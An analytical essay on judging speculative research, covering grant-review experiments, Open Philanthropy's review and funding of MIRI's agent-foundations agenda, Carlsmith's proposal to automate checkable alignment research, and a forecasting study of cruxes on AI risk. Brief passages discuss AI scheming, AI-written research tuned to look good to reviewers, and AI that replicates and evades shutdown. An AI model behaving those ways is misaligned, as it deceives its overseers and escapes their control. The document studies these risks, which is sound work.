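The divided proposal is now 0.16 points behind, which would matter only close to the funding line. With the figures for middling scores, it would be just 0.03 points behind. The reviewers' loss of disagreement may matter more, because their scores went from two points apart to 0.8, and a funder who sees only the revised scores can hardly tell that one of them had liked the proposal much more.

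The made-up range sometimes happened to contain the other reviewers' true average. In those 160 cases, reviewers lowered 40 scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of ten winners in the first competition and two of five in the second. But this subset had only about two reviews per proposal, so small changes could easily reorder the list. Lane and colleagues inferred from how reviewers responded to criticism that sharing scores favors conservative projects. They didn't measure how risky the proposals were or follow the projects afterward.

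### What the reviewers wrote

In the second competition, reviewers explained why they had or hadn't changed their scores. When they had seen scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments were about the proposal's merits, such as its impact, design or feasibility. The share was 74% when the scores they saw were higher and 62% when they matched. Comments about merits averaged 32 words, compared with 13 for the rest.

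One reviewer gave a proposal a 5, then lowered the score to 3 after seeing that other reviewers' scores ranged from 1 to 3. The reviewer explained that the applicants hadn't said how they would control for a confounding factor and that the clinical impact would be minimal. Another reviewer gave a 2 and kept it after seeing a range of 4 to 6, writing, "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

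The low scores were invented, so the first reviewer hadn't learned of the flaw from anyone else. The flaw may well have been real, since most proposals have flaws. Lane and colleagues think that low scores sent reviewers back to look for weaknesses they had missed. Reviewers may also have decided to lower the score first and then looked for a reason. Either way, a reviewer can nearly always find a true criticism of an early-stage proposal, as a critic of S can.

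An earlier draft of the study, *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, reports no measurable difference in how much weight reviewers gave to scores attributed to people from a similar field and scores attributed to people from a more distant one. If reviewers were treating the scores purely as information, they should probably have given more weight to those from the similar field.

### The penalty for novelty

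Sharing scores would hurt long shots in particular only if reviewers disagree about them more than about other proposals. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, ran an experiment with mock review comments and found that scores varied more for proposals described as riskier. They also found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores better than its strengths did.

Novel proposals may have a different problem. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) had 142 medical researchers each score 15 proposals on an endocrine disease, randomly assigned from a pool of 150. The reviewers worked alone and never saw each other's scores. A librarian labeled each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and Boudreau's team measured novelty as the share of pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in any of some 22 million published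 papers.

More novel proposals got lower scores, even though the call had encouraged unconventional ideas. A proposal one standard deviation more novel scored about a quarter of a point lower out of ten and ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, or about seven places out of 150. Scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for other proposals, so reviewers marked them down fairly uniformly.

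Doubts about feasibility explain only a small part of the penalty. Reviewers had rated feasibility separately, and controlling for those ratings reduced the penalty by only 23%. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have learned that novel work succeeds less often on average and so discount all of it. A reviewer who does this makes the same mistake as a judge who rejects S because it will probably fail, without considering the 100 units it might yield.

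The published version of the study, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), narrows the finding. The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and at low novelty, scores rose as novelty increased. The researchers could randomly assign reviewers to proposals, but they couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were. They controlled for many features of the proposals and their authors, but they can't rule out that very novel work really has worse prospects.

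Evidence from actual funding decisions is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes studies that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council and lower ratings for novel scientists in a Swiss program. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that novelty was associated with a higher chance of renewal. They also measured risk in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from earlier work and how extreme the results were. On each measure, the riskiest tenth of grants had a renewal rate 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the least risky tenth.

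These grants had all won funding once, so the study can't show what happened to proposals that reviewers initially rejected. But the study is a good reason not to equate "novel" with "risky". S might combine familiar methods and still have only a 5% chance of working.

### How scientists say they would treat disagreement

*Choose Your Moments*, by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), tests whether scientists would want a funder to reward disagreement among reviewers. In the main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants ranked real project descriptions four at a time. Each description came with 30 made-up review scores and their average. The average mattered most, with a one-standard-deviation increase raising a project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of the scores, which measures disagreement, raised the chance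 by 1.8 points.

The scientists slightly preferred proposals that divided reviewers. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance. In the worked example, the divided proposal starts with a variance of 1, because each score is one point from the average. By the scientists' preferences, it should start slightly ahead, as if its average were 5.1. Sharing scores cuts the average to 4.87 and the variance to about 0.17, which removes nearly all of the credit for disagreement.

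Unlike Lane and colleagues, Carson and colleagues found that bad reviews carried no extra weight. Replacing a middling score of 5 with a 1 hurt a project about as much as replacing it with a 9 helped. Both results can be right. The scientists in Carson's study acted as funders and saw all the scores at once, whereas the reviewers at the medical school committed to a score before learning that others disagreed. The scientists' choices were also hypothetical, and only about 9% of those contacted completed the experiments.

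Scientists whose own research was closer to a project were more willing to back it despite disagreement. In a second experiment, 250 scientists chose four of ten projects and then learned that their budget had shrunk. They tended to drop a project that had divided its reviewers. When the budget grew instead, they showed no tendency to add such a project. Carson and colleagues also applied the scientists' preferences to the original scores from both medical-school competitions. In each, a project that had divided its reviewers would have replaced one that narrowly won.

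### Whether criticism deserves more weight

Reviewers may be right to respond more to criticism. If a project needs every step to work, one fatal flaw can outweigh several strengths, and a reviewer who gives a low score may have seen that flaw. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because experts notice more problems.

Suppose low scores are three times as common for unsound proposals as for sound ones, while high scores are only twice as common for sound proposals as for unsound ones. A low score then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and a high score has a ratio of 2, so in log-odds the low score should move a reviewer about 1.6 times as far. Reviewers moved 0.73 points after seeing low scores and 0.46 after seeing high ones, which is about the same ratio. If scores track log-odds, a rational reviewer could show the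 same asymmetry that Lane and colleagues measured.

Even so, S would still be worth slightly more than N after one low score and one high score. Together, those scores have a likelihood ratio of 2/3, which would lower S's chance from 5% to about 3.4%.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that panels lose little by discounting a lone supporter. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, which makes sense if that reviewer knows something the others don't. Wang took 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and compared ways of choosing among them by how often the chosen papers were later cited. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery (1.1 percentile points worse, within the margin of error), while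 choosing those with the highest average score did 6.6 points better than a lottery.

This is evidence in favor of averages, but weaker evidence about long shots. Wang measured average citations, which can hide the rare large success that would justify funding S. Wang found no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The reviewers also judged finished papers, which contain results, rather than plans.

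A funder also has reason to fear waste. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that scientists may be overconfident about their own projects, and public funders answer to politicians who may prefer steady successes to occasional triumphs among many failures. They suspect the penalty for risk is still too large, partly because patents more often cited work from the riskier grants that were renewed. That evidence is suggestive at best, because riskier grants have more varied results, so the ones that win renewal could look better on average even if reviewers held every grant to the same standard.

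None of these experiments was a debate. The reviewers at the medical school never communicated with one another. They saw only invented score ranges, without reasons, and the applicants couldn't reply. In a debate, a proposer might have won back some of the lost points by explaining why a flaw didn't matter, or a skilled critic might have taken away more. Wang also reviews earlier studies of panels that did talk. Across a large set of panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. In another study, two panels discussed the same 65 proposals and agreed with each other no better afterward than if each had averaged its members' first scores.

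To find out whether criticism deserves its extra weight, a funder would have to record each reviewer's score before sharing it, fund some proposals by lottery regardless of score, and follow the funded projects for years. If low scores predicted failure about 1.6 times as strongly as high scores predicted success, reviewers would be right to weight criticism as they did. The funder would also have to measure the value of the successes, because even a very accurate forecast of failure could lead it to reject S too often.

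Wang describes the closest thing to such a trial, which was unplanned. Stimulus money let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants above the cutoff, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of one harsh review from that of a low average. In a proposal for Brookings (2023), Azoulay urges the NIH to study all its applications, including the rejected ones, and to run randomized trials of its review process. Past records alone can't answer the question about individual reviewers, because the NIH destroys their scores to protect confidentiality.

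## A funder's review of a speculative alignment agenda, 2016 to 2017

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, published many of the reviews behind its 2016 decision to fund speculative research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California nonprofit. MIRI's mathematical research was meant to keep very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy put a great deal of work into the review and remained unconvinced by the research, but it still gave MIRI $500,000, and much more the next year.

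### What agent foundations was for

MIRI's agenda, which it called agent foundations, aimed to work out how a machine should reason and make decisions in principle, before working out how to build one. For example, the usual rules of probability assume a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real machine can't work everything out, so it needs a sensible way to assign a probability to a claim like "the trillionth digit of pi is 5" before it has done the calculation. MIRI called this problem logical uncertainty. Another problem was how a program could trust the reasoning of a program much like itself, given that Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

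The agenda's link to safety is indirect. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, doubted that people could make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. MIRI hoped its theory would steer the field toward designs that people could understand. Nobody could test this, because such AI didn't exist and MIRI wasn't trying to write useful software in the meantime. When a reviewer complained that one algorithm would take exponential time, Soares replied that the existing ideal methods can't be computed at all, so a computable one is progress.

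In an appendix to Soares's comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, describes the order in which results should come. People first notice that a problem exists, then solve it for a computer of unlimited power, and only much later find a version that works in real systems. Stuart Armstrong, for example, had proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to its off switch. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because it got people past joking about the danger. He also expected the ideas that eventually matter to be so simple that reviewers would think they could have come up with them themselves.

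On this account, a sound agenda would produce failed proposals and unimpressive-looking ideas for years. So would an unsound one.

### Twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months, favoring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) and four technical advisers assessed four of the results. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

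The funder asked the two groups different questions, which Soares reproduces. Outside reviewers judged whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much the risk from AI would fall if more results like them followed. This division was sensible because a professor can check a proof today but has no special knowledge of what will make a future AI safe.

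Reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second judgment particularly tentative.

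Before the reviews, Soares had forecast how the outside reviewers would react.

| Subject of the paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | How reviewers reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Probabilities that learn from patterns | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressed |
| A theory of approximate prediction (draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Self-trust in proof software | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

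MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to talk with its researchers. If so, their reaction was weak evidence. Suppose reviewers had an 80% chance of being unimpressed by a sound agenda and a 90% chance of being unimpressed by an unsound one. A poor review would then lower the probability that the agenda was sound from 5% to only about 4.5%. Open Philanthropy recorded the prediction but saw no compelling alternative way to answer the question.

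Soares deserves some credit for writing this down beforehand, since anyone can explain away a bad review after it arrives. But the forecasts show only that Soares knew how computer scientists would react, which someone with a hopeless agenda could also know. Some forecasts were also off. The paper that Soares gave a 10% chance of a good reception got the best one. Soares would have been "quite surprised" if anyone had called the result on learning from patterns incorrect, yet one outside reviewer found gaps in the proof and said its validity couldn't be established. Soares admitted that the proof was lax, and a colleague posted clarifications.

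### What the reviewers wanted to see

Several reviewers asked for evidence that a near-term project would have had. The outside reviewer of the self-trust paper pointed out that nobody had yet used the method to verify anything of interest, and called the project high-risk and high-reward. A reviewer of the logic paper wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones didn't. Soares agreed with both reviewers.

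One adviser said they would rather see work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way to train AI by trial and error, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it improved the performance of modern systems. It is an excellent real example of direction N. Soares didn't dispute its value, but answered that machine-learning researchers would do such work anyway, so MIRI could add more elsewhere. That is a fair reply, and it doesn't depend on optimism about agent foundations. If someone else will pay for N regardless, paying for it adds little, and S can be the better choice even at a 1% chance of success.

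Another objection was that real AI systems would rely on rules of thumb rather than formal proofs, so paradoxes about self-reference wouldn't affect them. Soares answered that a rule of thumb approximates something, and if that thing doesn't work, the approximation probably won't either, but neither side could test this.

Soares also conceded that the two papers on probabilities weren't compelling separately. One method follows logic, so two claims that can't both be true get probabilities adding up to at most 1. The other learns from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi it assigns the same probability to a distant digit being 5 as to it being 3. MIRI had been surprised that the simplest ways of doing these two things didn't fit together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer grading either paper by itself could easily miss this.

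Open Philanthropy put the burden of proof on MIRI. It expected to stop renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research, and it wanted that case to be easier to evaluate. Soares thought that AI would probably be very hard to make safe without better theory, which in effect puts the burden on anyone who plans to do without it. It was fair to ask MIRI for its reasons, since it knew them best. But Soares found it "really difficult" to convey the mathematical intuitions behind its choice of problems, much like the programmer in Christiano's example who feels that some code will be hard to maintain. He hoped that a record of success or failure on such problems would eventually make the intuitions easier to judge.

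### Half a million dollars despite strong reservations

Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of doubts about the research. It thought a case could be made for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000 for one year. MIRI was then spending a little under $2 million a year.

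Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, mainly because it doubted its own verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. If the agenda was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because other funders were unlikely to step in. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in a neglected field, and thought MIRI's newer work on machine learning might turn out better. It credited MIRI with having described, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the staff time the review had taken up.

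So the grant partly bought option value, but several of these reasons would have applied even if agent foundations research were worthless. The grant is therefore poor evidence that a critical review can end in support for a speculative agenda on its merits.

### Dewey's critique

Dewey published a fuller critique in 2017, speaking for himself and not for Open Philanthropy. He accepted much of MIRI's starting point, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave agent foundations only about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe AI if little other safety research took place, and about 10% after allowing for other research. Both figures assume that the theory matures, so the project's overall chance of success would be lower.

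Dewey had three main reasons:

1. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. If MIRI's approach were going to work on advanced AI, some early version of it should probably be useful on current systems, especially if advanced AI resembles them.
2. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, including researchers who cared about safety and backed other ideas of MIRI's.
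3. Training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve looked more promising, and if it succeeded, it would leave little for agent foundations to add.

The point about current systems is a much better objection than "no results", because it includes a specific claim about what a sound version of the idea should have produced by now. Soares replied that AIXI, the best-known theory of this kind, had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He thought better comparisons were the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which tell engineers what they are trying to approximate. Those precedents are impressive, but they are famous because they worked, and an estimate of how often such theories succeed would have to count the forgotten ones too.

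Dewey supplied the best counterexample to the argument from a lack of advocates. MIRI's work on decision theory had won over few professional philosophers, yet Dewey thought it was very good, largely because a handful of philosophers who had studied it closely thought so. Poor communication could therefore hide good work. Dewey didn't extend this excuse to agent foundations as a whole, because the people who had examined it closely were mostly unimpressed. One commenter objected that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favored machine-learning approaches. Another replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and later moved away from it.

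The rival approach, largely Christiano's, may also have looked better because, as commenters pointed out, it had drawn far less public criticism than MIRI's ideas. Christiano answered that the newer approach was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticize, and that many of its problems would also arise in MIRI's approach. Still, a judge who counts known flaws will tend to prefer the idea with fewer critics.

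Soares later regretted trying to answer directly when Dewey asked which specific failure would occur if programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. He thought the honest reply was that MIRI looked for basic gaps in the theory of reasoning and didn't start from specific failures. It expected that filling those gaps would help with many failures at once. Dewey's question is a natural request for checkable evidence, but a sound agenda of this kind might have no good answer to it.

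Despite these doubts, Dewey thought someone should keep funding agent foundations at roughly its current size so people could find out if it was more important than it looked, but was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The $3.75 million grant

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intending to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy said it acted sooner than planned mainly because an unnamed machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively, and because it had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI was less likely to look like an outsized endorsement.

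The reviewer's identity mattered a great deal. This person was interested in AI safety and was regarded as an outstanding researcher in the machine learning field and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. But it wrote that it would not generally make such a grant "on the basis of this consideration alone". It treated the review as a significant addition to the original case, which included MIRI's thoughtfulness, unusual perspective and history in the field. On balance, it remained skeptical of the research because of its advisers' opinions and arguments.

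The review strengthened the case for a narrower claim, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is the right kind of claim to consider when evaluating a direction like S.

Logical induction was therefore not the only reason for the grant. An expert's opinion of a theorem persuaded the funder, and nobody had shown that the theorem made any AI system safer. A lone enthusiast can also be a poor guide, as Wang found with rejected conference papers. But Open Philanthropy knew who this enthusiast was, and most of the reviewers who were unimpressed in 2016 had never seen the work on logical induction.

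A critic of MIRI bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next evaluation of its research would be no more favorable than the last, and later conceded the bet.

### What became of the agenda

Before the larger grant ran out, MIRI began exploring new research directions while continuing agent foundations, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017). It kept most of the new work private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares says that the private project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

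Soares was describing the work begun in 2017, which sought new foundations for AI that didn't rely on standard machine learning. People sometimes misread his description as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. Public work closer to that older agenda continued, and MIRI named two theories from 2020 as its most interesting public results. Cartesian frames is a way to describe agents without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

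Soares didn't know whether the private project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. It stopped partly because advanced AI might arrive soon, and a theory that comes too late is worth nothing, however sound it is. Timing also affects the choice between S and N. If S has only a 50% chance of finishing in time, its expected value falls from 5 to 2.5, below N's 3.2. S needs better than a 64% chance to stay ahead of N. A critic can therefore be right that a long shot is too slow, even when its lack of results so far is a bad argument against its soundness.

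In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* ranked policy and communications above research. MIRI now thought the whole field of alignment very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The reviewers of 2016 had expected other technical research to do better, so MIRI's new position didn't concede their point. The record since 2016 doesn't settle who was right about agent foundations. Nobody has used it to make an advanced AI safe, but even its supporters would hardly have expected that by now.

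### Doing the checkable work first

AI developers now face a new form of the same choice, because AI systems can do some of the research. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that developers should first automate the alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. They could then use huge amounts of this research to help automate conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's distinction is about how people check an idea, not how deep it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

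Carlsmith favors this order because people have a good record of judging ordinary science and a much worse one of judging philosophy and predictions about the future. Automated researchers could run experiments on debate, on tools for reading a model's internal workings, and on whether a model that behaves well on easy problems also does so on hard ones. The results would help people decide when to trust an AI's conceptual work.

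This is a better argument for N than the usual one, because N's results would help the funder judge S. Suppose a funder has twenty independent ideas like S, each with a 5% chance of being sound. Backing one at random is worth 5. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty is sound, so a judge who could reliably pick out a sound one would raise the value of that grant to 64. Few investments in near-term work could match that, if the better judge did emerge in time.

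Some respondents doubted that the two kinds of research could be separated so neatly. One described finding two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The likely explanation is that one experiment wasn't measuring reabsorption, and someone has to think of that before anyone can test it. Carlsmith answered that people could test the explanation once an AI had proposed it. The critic replied that this works only for flaws the AI mentions. If the AI reports that a paper is missing nothing important, that is hard to check. Carlsmith thought that developers of ordinary AI products would face the same problem and have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

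Another critic worried that an AI trained to recognize good alignment research might instead learn to recognize research that looks good to people. The two would match on easy problems but differ on hard ones. A third argued that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can eventually measure its success by things like revenue, while they have to rely on fallible human judgment to evaluate alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and wanted developers to slow down either way.

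Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that hard-to-check judgments enter even at the stage when AI systems do mainly experimental work. They call the tasks that require these judgments "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear standards of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A developer can't safely release a powerful AI to see whether it does something terrible, so researchers test substitutes, such as its honesty in an evaluation. Anyone can check the score, but somebody still has to decide what it implies about an AI with real power, and no experiment available beforehand settles that.

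Combining results is just as hard. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers prove nothing. Allowing for that possibility, the chance of scheming is about 10%, a hundred times higher, even though every experiment was done correctly.

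In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistake, because it could lead to the release of a dangerous AI. They also expect errors in AI-written research to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them, since training rewards work that reviewers approve of.

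Carlsmith accepts that assembling the case for an AI's safety is partly conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that the first automated researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues have less faith in the human judgment this plan would rely on. They suggest measuring that judgment, either by giving AI systems research problems that people have solved but the systems haven't seen, or by having non-experts use AI help on questions experts can answer. Either test would provide some evidence of whether success on checkable work carries over to the rest.

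## Sceptics and worried experts look for predictions that would change their minds

People who disagree about a distant outcome can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change one of their minds about the larger claim. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a search for cruxes about whether AI will destroy humanity. The worried side defended a long argument about the future, much as a proposer defends S, and the skeptics mostly wanted demonstrations. After eight weeks, one of the best questions the two sides had found would close only about 5% of the gap between them. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

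### Two groups that understood each other

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

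Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, not to the skeptics' arguments.

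Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the deadlock. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could state the other's best arguments. Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried the method said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

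Each side thought the other's outcome would require a lot of luck. A skeptic might say that extinction requires five things to go wrong and give each a 25% chance, which makes the chance of extinction about 0.1%. A concerned participant might say that survival requires five things to go right, and even with a 95% chance for each, the chance of catastrophe is about 23%. These steps are hypothetical, but the totals are close to the real medians. The estimates depend heavily on which outcome each side treats as the default, and choosing a default is close to choosing who has the burden of proof.

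One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the burden of argument fell on the concerned group, because it predicts a break with history and so has to explain why the future will differ. Another agreed but didn't think this excused the group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. The second reader is right that being hard to defend doesn't make a position more credible. But history is a poor guide to a technology without precedent, and both groups listed that among the concerned group's best points.

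### What an answer is worth to one person

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and how high they would then consider the risk. The researchers calculated what the participants' risk estimates would be after a "no".

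Rosenberg and colleagues' first measure, value of information, is how much the answer to a question would change one person's belief on average. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. A "yes" would raise her estimate to 28%, and a "no" would lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates still average 20%, but Alice expects to move about 5.6 points up or down.

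The study scores this as a fall in uncertainty. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p),

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. If c is the chance of a "yes", the value of the question is

H(now) − [c × H(after yes) + (1 − c) × H(after no)].

Learning the answer to the question would lower Alice's uncertainty from 0.217 to about 0.213 on average. That is about 2% of the reduction she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Even this small reduction would put the question among the concerned group's best.

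The table gives median forecasts for some of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so a row doesn't describe any one participant.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of "yes": skeptics, concerned | Skeptics' risk estimate after yes, no | Concerned group's risk estimate after yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1%, 25% | 1.0%, 0.10% | 25%, 22.8% |
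| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5%, 30% | 1.0%, 0.02% | 28%, 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3%, 20% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 6%, 32.4% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2%, 11.5% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 40%, 18.9% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 2%, 23.8% |
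| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20%, 10% | 0.12%, 0.10% | 20%, 23.8% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10%, 25% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 25%, 25% |

Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, the question about superforecasters was worth 1.15% as much as the oracle's answer. For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers was worth 2.43% as much, but the median skeptic would ignore it. Participants probably took a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. These questions are easy to check, but they don't specify what the new evidence would be.

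The skeptics expect their estimates to move only a little, partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that chance alone would raise today's estimate above 0.1%. So a skeptic who expects to stay near 0.1% isn't necessarily being stubborn.

### What an answer is worth to a disagreement

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people on average. The question that scored highest was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers illustrate it with a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

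| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk estimate after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combine the two forecasts of a "yes" by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, about 21.7 points, which is one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which the researchers convert to 1.2 points.

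A "yes" would provide the kind of demonstration that skeptics ask for, yet it would widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael. Their views would move closer only if the evaluators found nothing, because Yael would then worry less. Yael sensibly treats finding nothing as mild evidence against the danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a lack of early results from S, which has a ratio of 0.92.

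The median skeptic would react to a "yes" much more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but sees only a 1% chance of getting one. Another skeptic said that even a "yes" might mean little, because the AI might barely qualify, it might have no tendency to harm anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. These points are reasonable, but they also show that people may not change their minds even when they get the evidence they asked for.

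Learning the answers to some questions would widen the gap on average. For example, a concerned participant at 30% would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while a skeptic at 0.0000001% wouldn't move either way. Since both thought it much more likely that the researchers wouldn't halve their estimates, they could expect to end up about 33 points apart instead of 30.

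All these numbers depend on people's guesses about their own future reactions, and those guesses may be poor. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median risk estimate if the answer turned out to be "yes" was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of it, the median was 17%, so a "yes" had gone from raising their estimate to lowering it. Participants considered each question separately, so the study can't show how much several surprises together would change anyone's estimate.

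### Why a clear answer can say so little

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Anyone will be able to look up the answer, but many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI.

The same outcome can also shift people's estimates in opposite directions. Ten participants in the study said a year of global growth above 15% by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Such growth could mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it. A judge who knew only that the prediction had come true couldn't tell which side it supported.

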